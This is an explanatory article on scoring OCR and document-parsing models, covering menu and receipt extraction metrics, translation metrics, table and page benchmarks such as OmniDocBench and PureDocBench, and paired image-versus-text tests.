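Counting invented dishes requires a score that starts from the model's list as well as from the menu. The usual pair is precision and recall, combined in a number called F1:

recall = correct items / items on the menu

precision = correct items / items the model listed

F1 = 2 × correct items / (items on the menu + items the model listed)

Suppose a menu has 20 dishes and a model lists 22. It gets 18 completely right. Two more have the right name but the wrong price, and the last two aren't on the menu at all. Recall is 18/20, or 90%. Precision is 18/22, or 82%, and F1 is 36/42, or 86%. Under MOTBench's rules, acc1 would be 100% and acc2 would be 90%, or higher if the correct prices of the two mispriced dishes appeared elsewhere in the output. If the model then invented 50 more dishes, neither of MOTBench's scores would fall, but F1 would drop to 36/92,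 or 39%.

An evaluator can also give partial credit by counting fields instead of whole items. With a name, a price and a unit for each dish, the menu has 60 fields and the model's list has 66, of which 58 are correct. Recall is then 97%, precision 88% and F1 92%. Counting by item is better for someone who will charge customers from the list, since a dish with a wrong price is no use to them. Counting by field is more useful for finding out what went wrong, because a misread price lowers both precision and recall, while an invented dish lowers only precision. A gap between precision and recall therefore suggests extra or missing dishes.

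To count the correct items, a program has to decide which line of the output corresponds to which dish. Matching by position doesn't work, because a model may read the columns of a menu in a different order from the annotator. Matching by name alone fails when a name appears twice. For example, a menu might offer a house salad as a starter at £5 and as a main course at £9. If the model lists the £9 salad first, pairing the two salads in order marks both prices wrong, even though the model transcribed them correctly.

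The standard solution is one-to-one matching. The program gives every pairing of a listed item with a menu item a difference score. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total score, using each item at most once. In the salad example, it pairs £5 with £5 and £9 with £9. If a model lists the same dish twice, one copy is left unmatched and lowers precision.

ExtractBench and ReceiptBench both work this way but define the cost differently. Zhang and colleagues count the fields that don't match. Wang and colleagues combine three measures of string similarity and one of similarity in meaning into a score between 0 and 1, then subtract it from 1. They accept a pair only if the cost is at most 0.25, and they never pair items whose amounts differ by more than 0.05. A menu test should probably be stricter about amounts, since that tolerance would accept £9.95 for a dish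 priced at £9.99.

Precision matters on real receipts because models sometimes invent content. Wang and colleagues counted 516 cases of invented content among Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 248 for a small Qwen model they had trained on their own data. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini often made one up. Some models also changed an item's price or added a nonexistent tax line to make the items add up to the total. Checking whether the lines add up would therefore pass some of the least faithful transcripts.

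### Scoring a translated menu

A dish name can have several correct translations, so a string search isn't enough to check a translation. MOTBench uses two machine translation metrics, and both need care when the text is a list of dish names.

BLEU measures how many short runs of words the translation shares with a reference translation written by a person. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text* (2026) uses it alongside the translation error rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, adjusted for length. In its standard form, BLEU is

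BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where p₁ is the share of the output's single words that are also in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. Scores usually run from 0 to 100.

BLEU multiplies the four shares, so it is zero whenever one of them is. If the reference is "Stir-fried beef with green peppers" and the model writes "Beef sautéed with green pepper", three of the model's five words match, and so does one two-word run, but no three-word run does. The score is zero, even though the translation would be good enough for any diner. Some versions of BLEU reduce this problem with small corrections. Still, the metric suits paragraphs better than dish names, and MOTBench seems to score each dish separately, since its overall figures equal the averages for the four image types weighted by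 number of dishes.

COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, given the original, the translation and a reference. Unlike BLEU, it can give credit for a synonym. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025), which uses COMET to evaluate its own model's translations, calls the metric widely used.

On MOTBench, however, COMET scores don't start at zero. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two weak older models, scored 0 on BLEU for every type of image, but their COMET scores were 45.97 from English to Chinese and 39.26 from Chinese to English. Their COMET scores also matched to two decimal places for each image type, which would be unlikely if they had produced different bad translations. Most likely neither model gave any usable translation, and these are the scores for an empty answer.

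*PATIMT-Bench* (2025), another test of translating text in images, also reports low-quality output with COMET scores in the forties. One system, an OCR model followed by a language model, scored 38.2 on BLEU and 75.5 on COMET when translating marked regions from English to Chinese, but 11.6 and 45.9 on full images.

It makes sense, then, to read a COMET score as a distance from the floor. The table does this for five models on MOTBench.

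| Model | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMET | Above floor | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMET | Above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.9 | 55.1 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 44.4 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 63.4 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 51.0 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 | 13.0 | 53.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 45.3 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 | 62.5 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.7 | 75.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 | 71.2 | 32.0 |

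From Chinese to English, GPT-4o's raw COMET score is 72% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. After subtracting the floor from both scores, it is 37%, which fits the difference in BLEU much better. The floor is also lower from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese, so a raw score of 55 indicates a better translation in the first direction.

The translation score alone doesn't show whether a model misread the menu or translated it badly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored almost the same on Chinese-to-English translation, but when transcribing, GPT-4o found only 53% of the Chinese names and Gemini 1.5 Flash found 93%. GPT-4o's problem was probably reading, while Gemini's came later, in the translation or the form of its answer. Evaluators can make this comparison for any model by running both tasks on the same menus.

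The format of the answer matters because a program has to find each dish's translation before scoring it. Wu and colleagues tested fixed rules and a language model against human extraction, again on MiniCPM-V 2.6's output. Here the language model did better, at 93% against 86% from English to Chinese and 92% against 67% from Chinese to English. That makes sense, since a program can search for a known dish name but not for a translation it hasn't seen. An error rate of 7 or 8% is still large. If a failed extraction earns only the floor score, a model whose other translations average 65 from Chinese to English would lose about two points, more than the 1.2-point gap between GPT-4.5 (62.5) and Moonshot-V1-8K (63.7).

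A newer approach is to have a language model grade the translation directly. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) describes OCRBench v2.1, a revision of OCRBench v2 that uses fixed rules to score everything except translation. For translation, an LLM judges whether the output and the reference mean the same thing. Its instructions are to ignore harmless differences in format and to accept extra explanation as long as the meaning is complete and nothing contradicts it, so this judge wouldn't catch invented dishes either. The revision also corrected annotations and changed several other metrics, so v2.1 scores aren't comparable with the original leaderboard.

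### Receipts, and how newer models do

No one appears to have published MOTBench scores for current models. The 2026 benchmark *CulturalMenuBench* uses yes/no questions about photographs of food and cooking, such as whether a dish belongs to a given cuisine, so it doesn't test menu transcription despite its name.

Receipts are the closest substitute for menus, and there are many more of them. Like menus, they list items with prices, but they usually have one column of items, plainer type and a total at the bottom. Wang and colleagues compare the main public sets, which appear below with MOTBench.

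| Dataset | Images | Fields marked on each image |
|---|---|---|
| SROIE (2019) | 1,000 retail receipts | 4 |
| CORD (2019) | 1,000 retail and restaurant receipts | 8 |
| WildReceipt (2021) | 1,765 retail receipts | 25 |
| ReceiptSense (2024) | 20,000 retail receipts | 5 |
| MOTBench (2025) | 130 menus | Every dish, with price and unit |
| ReceiptBench (2026) | 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills | 19, one of them a list of all line items |

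CORD is the closest to a menu because many of its receipts list dishes. But like DocVQA, it is old enough that models may have memorised some of it. Many receipt datasets also focus on a few fields, such as the shop, the date and the total, and a model can get these right without reading the list of items.

On ReceiptBench's test set of 2,000 images, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.87 for putting values such as dates into a standard format, but only 0.49 for the list of line items. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 and 0.58. Part of the gap comes from the strict matching, which also considers attributes such as whether tax applies to an item. Part of it may come from conventions that a model can't guess, such as whether a service charge counts as an item. Wang and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the list from 0.49 to 0.65 by training it on their annotated receipts, and some of that improvement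 probably came from learning the annotators' conventions. Showing each model a worked example in the prompt can reduce the effect of these conventions on the scores.

Models that score about the same on clean documents can differ widely on poor scans. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) compared models on invoices and receipts. On clean invoices, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5% and GPT-5 mini 96.3%, but on scanned receipts Gemini scored 87.5% and GPT-5 mini 53.9%.

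The newest models transcribe printed text almost perfectly. One task in RISE's benchmark of historical documents, run at the University of Basel, is to transcribe 18th- and 19th-century German advertisements printed in Fraktur, an ornate Gothic typeface. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.1, and Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 all scored 98.4. The identical scores suggest that little of the remaining error comes from how well a model reads. Perhaps the four models' transcripts all differ from the reference in the same places.

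Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 models top Roboflow's November 2026 ranking. GPT-6.2 Sol, allowed to reason at length, scored 98.5% on transcription, 94.5% on filling in structured fields and 83.5% on reading a single value. Some of the difference comes from the images, since the single-value tasks include reading electricity meter dials and licence plate numbers. Some comes from the scoring, because a single value has to match exactly, while a transcript earns partial credit if it is nearly correct.

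Character scores are hard to convert into a number of correct dishes. Suppose a menu has 23 items of about 30 characters each, or about 690 characters in all, and a model gets 98.5% of them right. It makes about ten errors. If they are all in one smudged line, 22 of the 23 items are correct. If each error is in a different item's price, only 13 items are correct.

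## Scoring tables and full pages, clean and photographed

A program can score a menu dish by dish because a menu is a list. A page of an annual report may hold two columns of text, a table with merged headings and a formula, which don't fit in a single list. Page-parsing benchmarks therefore normally score each kind of content with its own metric and then average the results.

### Four metrics and an average

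*OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure that several later benchmarks reuse. Before computing any scores, a program extracts the tables, formulas and code blocks from the model's Markdown, then splits the remaining text into paragraphs. It pairs these with the blocks that annotators marked on the page, merging neighbouring paragraphs if the model split a block that the annotators kept whole.

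For plain text, the score is the edit distance, meaning the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string:

text edit = edit distance / length of the longer string

A distance of zero means a perfect match. If the text on a page is "14.50" and the model writes "14.80", one of the five characters is wrong, so the distance is 0.2. On a page of 2,000 characters, the same mistake adds only 0.0005.

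The choice of denominator matters when a model writes too much. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance by the length of the reference and caps the result at 1. If a model transcribes a page of 1,000 characters perfectly and then writes it all out again, this gives a distance of 1, the worst possible, while dividing by the 2,000 characters of output would give 0.5.

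Tables need a metric that takes account of rows and columns. TEDS, or tree-edit-distance similarity, treats an HTML table as a tree in which the table contains rows and the rows contain cells. It counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other:

TEDS = 1 − tree edit distance / number of nodes in the larger tree

Adding or removing a node costs 1. Changing the text of a cell costs the normalised edit distance between the old and new text, so between 0 and 1. Take this small table:

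| Dish | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 6.00 | 8.50 |
| Risotto | 12.50 | 15.00 |
| Gnocchi | 11.00 | 14.00 |

The tree has 17 nodes: one for the table, four for the rows and 12 for the cells. Suppose the model swaps 12.50 and 15.00. Turning one price into the other takes two substitutions in five characters, so each of the two cells adds 0.4 to the edit distance. TEDS is therefore 1 − 0.8/17, or about 0.95, even though a third of the prices are wrong and the small risotto is listed at a higher price than the large one. In a table of 20 rows and three columns, the same swap would leave TEDS at 0.99.

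Formulas have a different problem, because LaTeX offers many ways to write the same thing. Character detection matching, or CDM, gets around this by rendering both formulas as images and checking which characters match:

CDM = 2 × matched characters / (characters in the output + characters in the reference)

CDM is the F1 score from the menu example, applied to characters, and benchmarks usually report it out of 100. Like F1, it is a poor guide to how many formulas are entirely right. In 2024, Ouyang and colleagues measured a CDM of 86.8 for GPT-4o and 86.6 for Mathpix, a commercial conversion tool. GPT-4o got 65.5% of the formulas completely right, but Mathpix got only 2.8%, because it sometimes left out punctuation such as commas.

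The last metric, reading order, is also an edit distance, but over the sequence of text blocks. If a page has two columns of three blocks, numbered 1 to 6 in reading order, and a model reads straight across, it produces 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Restoring the right order takes four edits, so the distance is 4/6, or 0.67, even if every word is correct.

The OmniDocBench overall score, as benchmarks now use it, is the mean of the first three:

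overall = ((1 − text edit) × 100 + TEDS + CDM) / 3

with TEDS and CDM on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading order is reported separately and doesn't count. The 2024 paper used a different overall score, an average of four edit distances that did include reading order, so its totals can't be compared with recent ones. Some papers also use the name "normalised edit distance" for the similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, so it is worth checking whether high or low is good.

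Models differ in where they put headers, footers, page numbers, footnotes and captions, so OmniDocBench matches these elements and then leaves them out of the scores. This avoids penalizing models for placement, but it also means a system can drop every footnote from a set of accounts without lowering its score.

### When a good table score hides a bad table

Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench*, argue that TEDS and similar metrics put too much weight on a table's structure and too little on its headings. Their alternative, TableRecordMatch, treats each row as a record whose values are labelled by the column headings. The program pairs the true records with the predicted ones and gives each pair a score:

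record score = cells with the same heading and the same value / all headings found in either record

It adds up these scores and divides by the number of records in the longer table. The order of the rows and columns makes no difference. Here are three changes to the table above, scored both ways:

| Change to the table | TEDS | TableRecordMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 12.50 and 15.00 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
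| Swap the headings "Small" and "Large" | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Move the whole "Large" column in front of "Small" | 0.75 | 1.00 |

TEDS gives its lowest score to moving the "Large" column, the only change that would make no difference to a customer or a database. Swapping the headings scores higher, even though it makes every price wrong.

TableRecordMatch doesn't suit tables with headings both along the top and down the side, or with several separate header rows. Zhang and colleagues mark such tables by hand and score them only with GriTS, an older metric that compares tables as grids of cells. For all other tables, they average the two metrics.

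GriTS can also score layout and content separately. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) rendered English tables as clean images and asked models to rebuild them in HTML, Markdown or LaTeX. Layout scores were consistently higher than cell-text scores. Gemma 3 27B, for example, scored 0.97 for layout and 0.86 for text when it rebuilt HTML tables in HTML. The gap was small for the strongest models, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.98 for layout and 0.97 for text on the same task.

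The requested output format can affect a model's score more than how well it reads the table. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.05 for layout when asked to rebuild those tables in HTML and 0.96 when asked for Markdown. Only 6% of its HTML outputs were usable, so the low score reflects a failure to produce valid HTML. Qwen3-VL-30B always produced valid HTML and Markdown, but between 5% and 23% of its LaTeX tables failed to compile. Reporting the share of usable outputs next to the accuracy helps, since a better prompt or another format may fix unusable outputs but probably won't fix reading errors.

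Ahsan and colleagues also asked questions about structure, such as what a given row contains. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash retrieved the right column over 93% of the time and the right row less than 6% of the time. Some of their failures on other structural questions came from unstated counting conventions. When the prompt specified that the header didn't count as a row and that numbering started at zero, GPT-5.2's accuracy at finding the first cell rose by 84 points. The same instructions made almost no difference to row retrieval, so those failures are harder to attribute to counting conventions.

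### Pass/fail tests

olmOCR-bench, published in 2025, checks facts about the output instead of computing a similarity score, much as programmers test software. It has 1,403 pages and 7,010 tests. One test might require that a certain sentence appears, another that one passage comes before another, and a third that the cell to the right of "Risotto" contains 12.50. The score is the share of tests passed. The swapped prices would fail the third test, but they lower the TEDS score by only 0.05.

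Pass/fail tests are also easy to interpret and can allow for harmless differences in format. Their weakness is coverage. For example, olmOCR-bench has about five tests per page, so most of a dense page goes unchecked. Zhang and colleagues add that 42% of its pages are mathematics papers and that its table tests check only neighbouring cells, not merged cells or heading levels.

ParseBench keeps the idea and adds many more tests. It has 169,011 rules for 2,078 pages, mostly from insurance, finance and government documents. The 507 pages of running text have about 290 rules each. Rules check whether the output leaves out sentences, adds sentences that aren't on the page, or has the wrong count of any digit. One rule for each pair of consecutive sentences checks reading order. Unlike the OmniDocBench overall score, the text score includes reading order, at half the weight of correctness.

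Even this many rules can miss errors. The digit count would miss our swapped prices, since swapping 12.50 and 15.00 leaves the same digits overall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't catch errors that cancel out this way.

ParseBench covers three other abilities. For charts, the system has to produce a table of values, and a program checks up to ten data points per chart, with a tolerance of 1% by default when the chart doesn't print its values. Formatting rules check whether the system keeps marks that change the meaning. For example, if it drops the line from "~~$49.99~~ $39.99", a reader sees two valid prices. Location tests check whether the system can point to where on the page each element came from.

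| Method | Tables | Charts | Text | Formatting | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse Agentic | 90.7 | 78.1 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9 | 64.8 | 86.2 | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 86.0 | 1.6 | 84.9 | 51.9 | 73.8 |
| Dots OCR 1.5 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 90.0 | 47.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 69.8 | 30.1 | 82.3 | 45.8 | 6.2 |

The team makes LlamaParse, which came first, so its lead deserves some scepticism. The choice of abilities tested also favours a product built to cover all of them. Still, the data and scoring code are public, and the results for other systems are useful. Azure and Dots OCR read tables nearly as well as Gemini but barely attempt charts. Frontier VLMs drafted the annotations and people corrected them, which might slightly favour models that make similar choices.

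Price was a poor predictor of quality. Zhang and colleagues configured most of the commercial VLMs to cost roughly one cent a page. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 8.5 cents a page but scored lower overall than Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning, as did GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at their default settings.

### OmniDocBench and its ceiling

OmniDocBench is the most common benchmark for page parsing. Ouyang and colleagues started from over 200,000 PDFs, picked 6,000 pages that looked different from one another, and cut these to 981 pages of nine types, from academic papers and textbooks to newspapers and handwritten notes. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages and version 1.6 has 1,651. *WeVisDoc* (2026), a report on a parsing model, uses version 1.6, while the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) uses versions 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6 for different tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number.

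In late 2024, the best table score on the benchmark's English pages was a TEDS of 78.6. All the VLMs did badly on newspapers, with text edit distances between 0.68 and 0.90, compared with 0.17 for the best pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues blamed limits on input resolution and output length.

Scores on the original digital pages have since become near-perfect, according to *Real5-OmniDocBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The team printed and scanned all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench version 1.5, and the results on these scans support that description. Six of the 12 specialised VLMs scored above 90 overall. The leader, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, scored 94.7, with a text edit distance of 0.036 and a TEDS of 94.1. The team works at Baidu, which makes that model, but a competitor's model, GLM-OCR, scored 92.7.

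A score of 100 is probably out of reach, because some of the reference annotations are wrong. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows version 1.5 annotations with missing words, invented text and faulty table structures. There is no published count of these errors, so it is unclear how much of the last five points they explain. But a half-point gap between two leading models, such as the one between GLM-OCR and MinerU2.5-Pro on the scans, is too small to mean much.

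### PureDocBench

The same 2026 paper introduces PureDocBench, a much harder benchmark of 1,475 pages from ten domains, including finance, medicine, law and logistics. Language models wrote each page as HTML, and a browser turned it into an image. The team did this partly to avoid pages that models had seen in training. The HTML contains all the text, tables and formulas, so a language model could extract the reference from it without reading an image. Programs and human reviewers then checked every page.

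Each page comes in three versions with the same reference:

- Clean: the image straight from the browser.
- Digital: the clean image after simulated damage, such as aging, photocopying, poor lighting or heavy compression.
- Real: a phone photograph of a print or photocopy, a photograph of a screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media.

That makes 4,425 images. The content is the same in all three versions, so a lower score on the second or third must come from the condition of the image. The scoring follows OmniDocBench, and the main score is the average of the overall scores for the three versions.

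The team tested 58 models released up to September 2026. The best model averaged 79.7 over the three versions, the mean across models was 63.8, and only seven models passed 75. Scores averaged 3.3 points lower on the digital versions than on the clean images, and 11.6 points lower on the real ones. The table shows some of the models, with a reading-order score in the last column, also averaged over the three versions.

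| Model | Type | Clean | Digital | Real | Average | Reading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 60.4 |
| TeleOCR | Specialist | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 78.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General | 80.5 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 61.5 |
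| WeVisDoc-4B | Specialist | 79.6 | 78.0 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialist | 75.9 | 71.8 | 62.6 | 70.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 | 69.2 | 53.7 |
| GLM-OCR | Specialist | 68.7 | 63.1 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 48.9 |

The GPT-6.2 models and Gemini 4, which lead the Roboflow ranking described earlier, aren't among the 58.

General VLMs lost fewer points than specialist parsers when the image got worse. They lost an average of 1.8 points on simulated digital damage and 9.3 on real captures. Specialists that work in several stages, such as finding the layout and then reading each region, lost 5.2 and 14.2, and those that go straight from image to text lost 4.1 and 13.0. As a result, Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth on clean pages, where TeleOCR was best, to first on real captures. But GPT-5.6 Sol, also a general VLM, lost 12.6 points on real captures, and Claude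 Opus 5 did worse on simulated damage than on real captures.

Size did not guarantee a good score. MinerU2.5-Pro, with 1.2 billion parameters, almost tied with Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion. A small specialist model may well be the sensible choice for anyone processing millions of clean pages.

The overall score leaves out reading order, which is the weakest area for the leader, GLM-5.3-Flash. It scored 60.4 there, nearly 15 points below TeleOCR. If reading order counted as a fourth equal component, TeleOCR would lead with 77.7, and GLM-5.3-Flash would drop to 74.9, about level with Qwen3.8-27B. GLM-5.3-Flash is still the better choice for extracting only the tables from a set of accounts, because it has the highest table score, 87.3, but TeleOCR is probably better for feeding two-column reports to a search engine or a screen reader.

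An average of three components can also be low because one of them is zero. OpenOCR, the lowest-ranked system, scored 58.3 on text but zero on tables, which left it with 29.5 overall. It might still be good enough for a page without tables.

Some of the loss on real captures comes from illegible images. Two reviewers examined the long pages most likely to have become illegible and found 83 real images, or 5.6%, that people couldn't reliably read. Without these images, the 51 models in the check scored an average of 2.3 points higher on real captures, which is about a fifth of the average loss. The ranking hardly changed, and no model moved more than two places.

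The errors on readable pages barely change the edit distance. GLM-OCR changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370, although the amount in words on the same page was correct. On a dashboard with uneven lighting, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a growth rate of +11% into 112%, though it read the figure correctly on the clean and real versions. On a photograph of a creased menu, MinerU2.5-Pro left "Hazelnut" out of a dish of Jerusalem artichoke, hazelnut and truffle, which could be dangerous for a diner with an allergy.

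PureDocBench has little handwriting and few pages that look like old books, because a browser can't produce them convincingly. It also inherits the weaknesses of the OmniDocBench metrics, as the team acknowledges.

### One model, two benchmarks

GLM-OCR scored 92.7 on the scanned OmniDocBench pages and 68.7 on the clean PureDocBench pages. Both benchmarks use the same formula for the overall score, and clean images should be easier to read than scans, so the 24-point gap must come from the pages, their references or the model's familiarity with them. Cui and colleagues found that specialised models read text on scans almost as accurately as on the digital originals, so using the scans shouldn't distort the comparison much.

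The gap is widest for formulas, where GLM-OCR's score fell from 91.1 to 57.9. Its text score fell from 94.6 to 68.6, and its table score only from 92.3 to 79.4.

Seven other specialised models appear in both studies:

| Model | OmniDocBench, scanned | PureDocBench, clean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| GLM-OCR | 92.7 | 68.7 | 24.0 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.1 | 75.9 | 16.2 |
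| MinerU2.5 | 90.1 | 74.9 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 55.5 | 34.1 |
| MonkeyOCR-pro-3B | 86.9 | 62.2 | 24.7 |
| dots.ocr | 86.9 | 72.0 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 86.2 | 53.5 | 32.7 |

All eight models lost at least 14.9 points. Such a large drop for every model suggests that PureDocBench is harder in general, or that its references follow conventions these models weren't trained on, such as whether a row of figures on a dashboard counts as a table. The rest of the drop varies by model. The top three models on the scans rank in the opposite order on PureDocBench, and the rank correlation over all eight is only about 0.43.

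The drops may be uneven because developers tuned some models to OmniDocBench, whose pages have been public since 2024, or because those pages ended up in training data. A model can overfit to a benchmark's style even without training on any of its pages. Some models may also handle unfamiliar layouts better. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two benchmarks' pages differ in so many ways at once. GLM-OCR's score of 68.7 may also not match its accuracy on real documents, because PureDocBench pages are synthetic, and a medical bill generated by a language model may be denser or odder than a real one.

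The comparison shows that a score above 90 on OmniDocBench doesn't carry over to other pages, even clean ones. Someone choosing a parser for invoices would learn more from testing candidates on 50 of their own invoices than from either benchmark.

### Photographs of real documents

Cui and colleagues scanned and photographed the OmniDocBench pages, which makes it possible to check PureDocBench's results on real documents. Each of the 1,355 pages has five versions: scanned, bent or crumpled, photographed from a screen, badly lit, and photographed at an angle. The team printed the pages at 1,200 dpi to limit damage from printing and photographed them with several brands of phone.

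Many systems lost the most points on photographs taken at an angle. PP-StructureV3, a traditional pipeline, fell from 84.7 on scans to 38.0, because its layout rules are designed for straight lines. MinerU2.5-Pro fell from 92.1 to 81.3 and GLM-OCR from 92.7 to 85.4. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.5 on both.

This fits the finding that general VLMs are more robust, again with exceptions. GPT-5.2 lost nine points on angled photographs, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a small specialist, lost only two and led in every condition. Cui and colleagues attribute its robustness to training on images with varied damage. If they are right, specialists aren't inherently fragile, and their larger losses on PureDocBench may come from what most of them were trained on. However, Baidu built both the model and the test.

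An evaluator can use the same design on a small scale by printing 50 pages that already have a checked transcript, photographing them the way users would, and scoring the clean pages and the photographs against the same transcripts. The evaluator can also have a person read each photograph first, so that illegible ones aren't counted as model errors.

### Languages other than English and Chinese

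Most of these pages are in English or Chinese. Almost every system in the 2024 OmniDocBench results did worse on Chinese than on English, as GPT-4o did on menus. Two newer tests cover more languages. MDPBench has 850 pages in 17 languages, with three photographs of each page, and MORE has about 1,300 images in 149 languages.

Gabburo and colleagues tested 45 open models on English, French, German, Italian and Spanish documents. Their benchmark, MDU, has 23,146 examples and 13 tasks, from transcription to translation and questions about tables. Thirty-four models scored highest in English, and 42 scored lowest in German. The average scores were 55.7 in English and 50.6 in German, with the other three languages in between.

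The gap between a model's best and worst language was about the same for larger models, averaging 5.7 points for models under 10 billion parameters and 5.2 for those above 40 billion. The documents differ by language, and over a third of the Italian ones are about law, but adjusting for subject matter barely changed the gap. These averages cover many tasks besides reading, so they don't show whether German pages are harder to transcribe or harder to use.

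The leading models were from the Qwen family, and so was the model that wrote the reference answers. Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size. Their advantage was about three times as large on tasks scored against a written reference as on the two tasks scored in other ways. Part of their lead therefore probably comes from writing in the same style as the reference, and comparisons between model families on this benchmark should account for that.

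The benchmark results also confirm that a model can transcribe text well and do poorly on everything else. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small specialist model, came second on text extraction with 81.8 but scored 19.7 on picking out names and other entities. dots.ocr scored 75.6 and 0.3 on the same two tasks, because it answered every request with its standard page transcript.

Food was the hardest document subject, though the subjects differed by only a few points. The team thinks some subjects were harder because they are full of menus, forms, posters and tables, while the easier ones are mostly ordinary prose.

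## Giving the model the same text as an image and as typed text

Suppose a VLM is given a photograph of a menu and recommends the frangipane tart to a diner who can't eat nuts. It may have misread the menu, or it may lack the information that frangipane contains almonds. Typing out the menu and asking again helps to tell which. If the model now warns the diner, it had the information about almonds, and the error occurred somewhere between the image and the answer.

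### The paired test

The evaluator collects questions with checkable answers, along with the exact text needed to answer them. The model gets each question twice, in separate conversations, once with the text typed and once with the text as an image. The difference in accuracy is the modality gap:

modality gap = accuracy on typed text − accuracy on the same text as an image

A positive gap means the model did worse with images. Comparing the two versions cancels out whatever affects both equally, such as the model's knowledge, the difficulty of the question and the scoring rule. Text-only exams can therefore be used as reading tests.

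Clavié and Brand built ReadBench this way in May 2025 from five text benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice exams: MMLU-Redux, which covers many school and professional subjects; the harder MMLU-Pro; and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The other two, BABILong and LongBench, contain questions about passages of up to 8,000 tokens. They set the text in 12-point Arial on A4 pages, took up to 35 questions from each subset and averaged three runs.

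An evaluator also has to decide how much of the prompt to put in the image. Clavié and Brand kept the question typed, much as people usually do when they query documents, and rendered only the passage or, for the exams, the answer options. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, rendered the question and the options together. Lyu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *PixelWorld*, rendered everything, including the instructions, and added noise to imitate a camera.

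How much of the text goes in the image can matter more than the choice of model. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's score dropped by 0.56 points in ReadBench when it read text from an image instead of as typed text, and by more than 25 points in PixelWorld. ReadBench put only the answer options in the image, while PixelWorld put the whole problem there. Noise, the prompts or a different version of GPT-4o could also explain part of the difference.

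It is still unclear whether mixing the two forms is harmful in itself. On questions about tables, Lyu and colleagues often got lower scores from a typed question with an image of the table than from either form alone. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on typed, image and mixed versions of the same questions, and found that models did better on the mixed version than on the image version on average.

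The pairing doesn't control for length. In a model with 28-by-28-pixel tokens, a ReadBench page takes about 1,090 visual tokens, while the same words typed take about 670. *VTCBench*, which tests whether images can shorten long inputs, uses one visual token for every two text tokens in its main setting, so any loss in performance there includes the effect of compression.

The prompts can't be quite identical either. Lyu and colleagues had to tell the model to follow the instruction in the image, which makes no sense when the instruction is typed.

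Sometimes the two versions contain different information. A typed formula may be a string of LaTeX commands, while the image shows the rendered symbols. Van Sprang and colleagues left out questions with LaTeX because transcripts of them are ambiguous. Lyu and colleagues used OCR output as the typed version of a set of slides, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 34 points higher from the images. This isn't evidence of a negative modality gap, because OCR loses layout and pictures and may misread words. Measuring the gap requires a typed version that matches the text in the image.

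### Two kinds of disagreement

After both runs, each question falls into one of four groups. Here are invented results for two models on 100 questions:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 74 | 60 |
| Right only from typed text | 6 | 20 |
| Right only from the image | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong both ways | 19 | 5 |
| **Typed score** | 80 | 80 |
| **Image score** | 75 | 75 |

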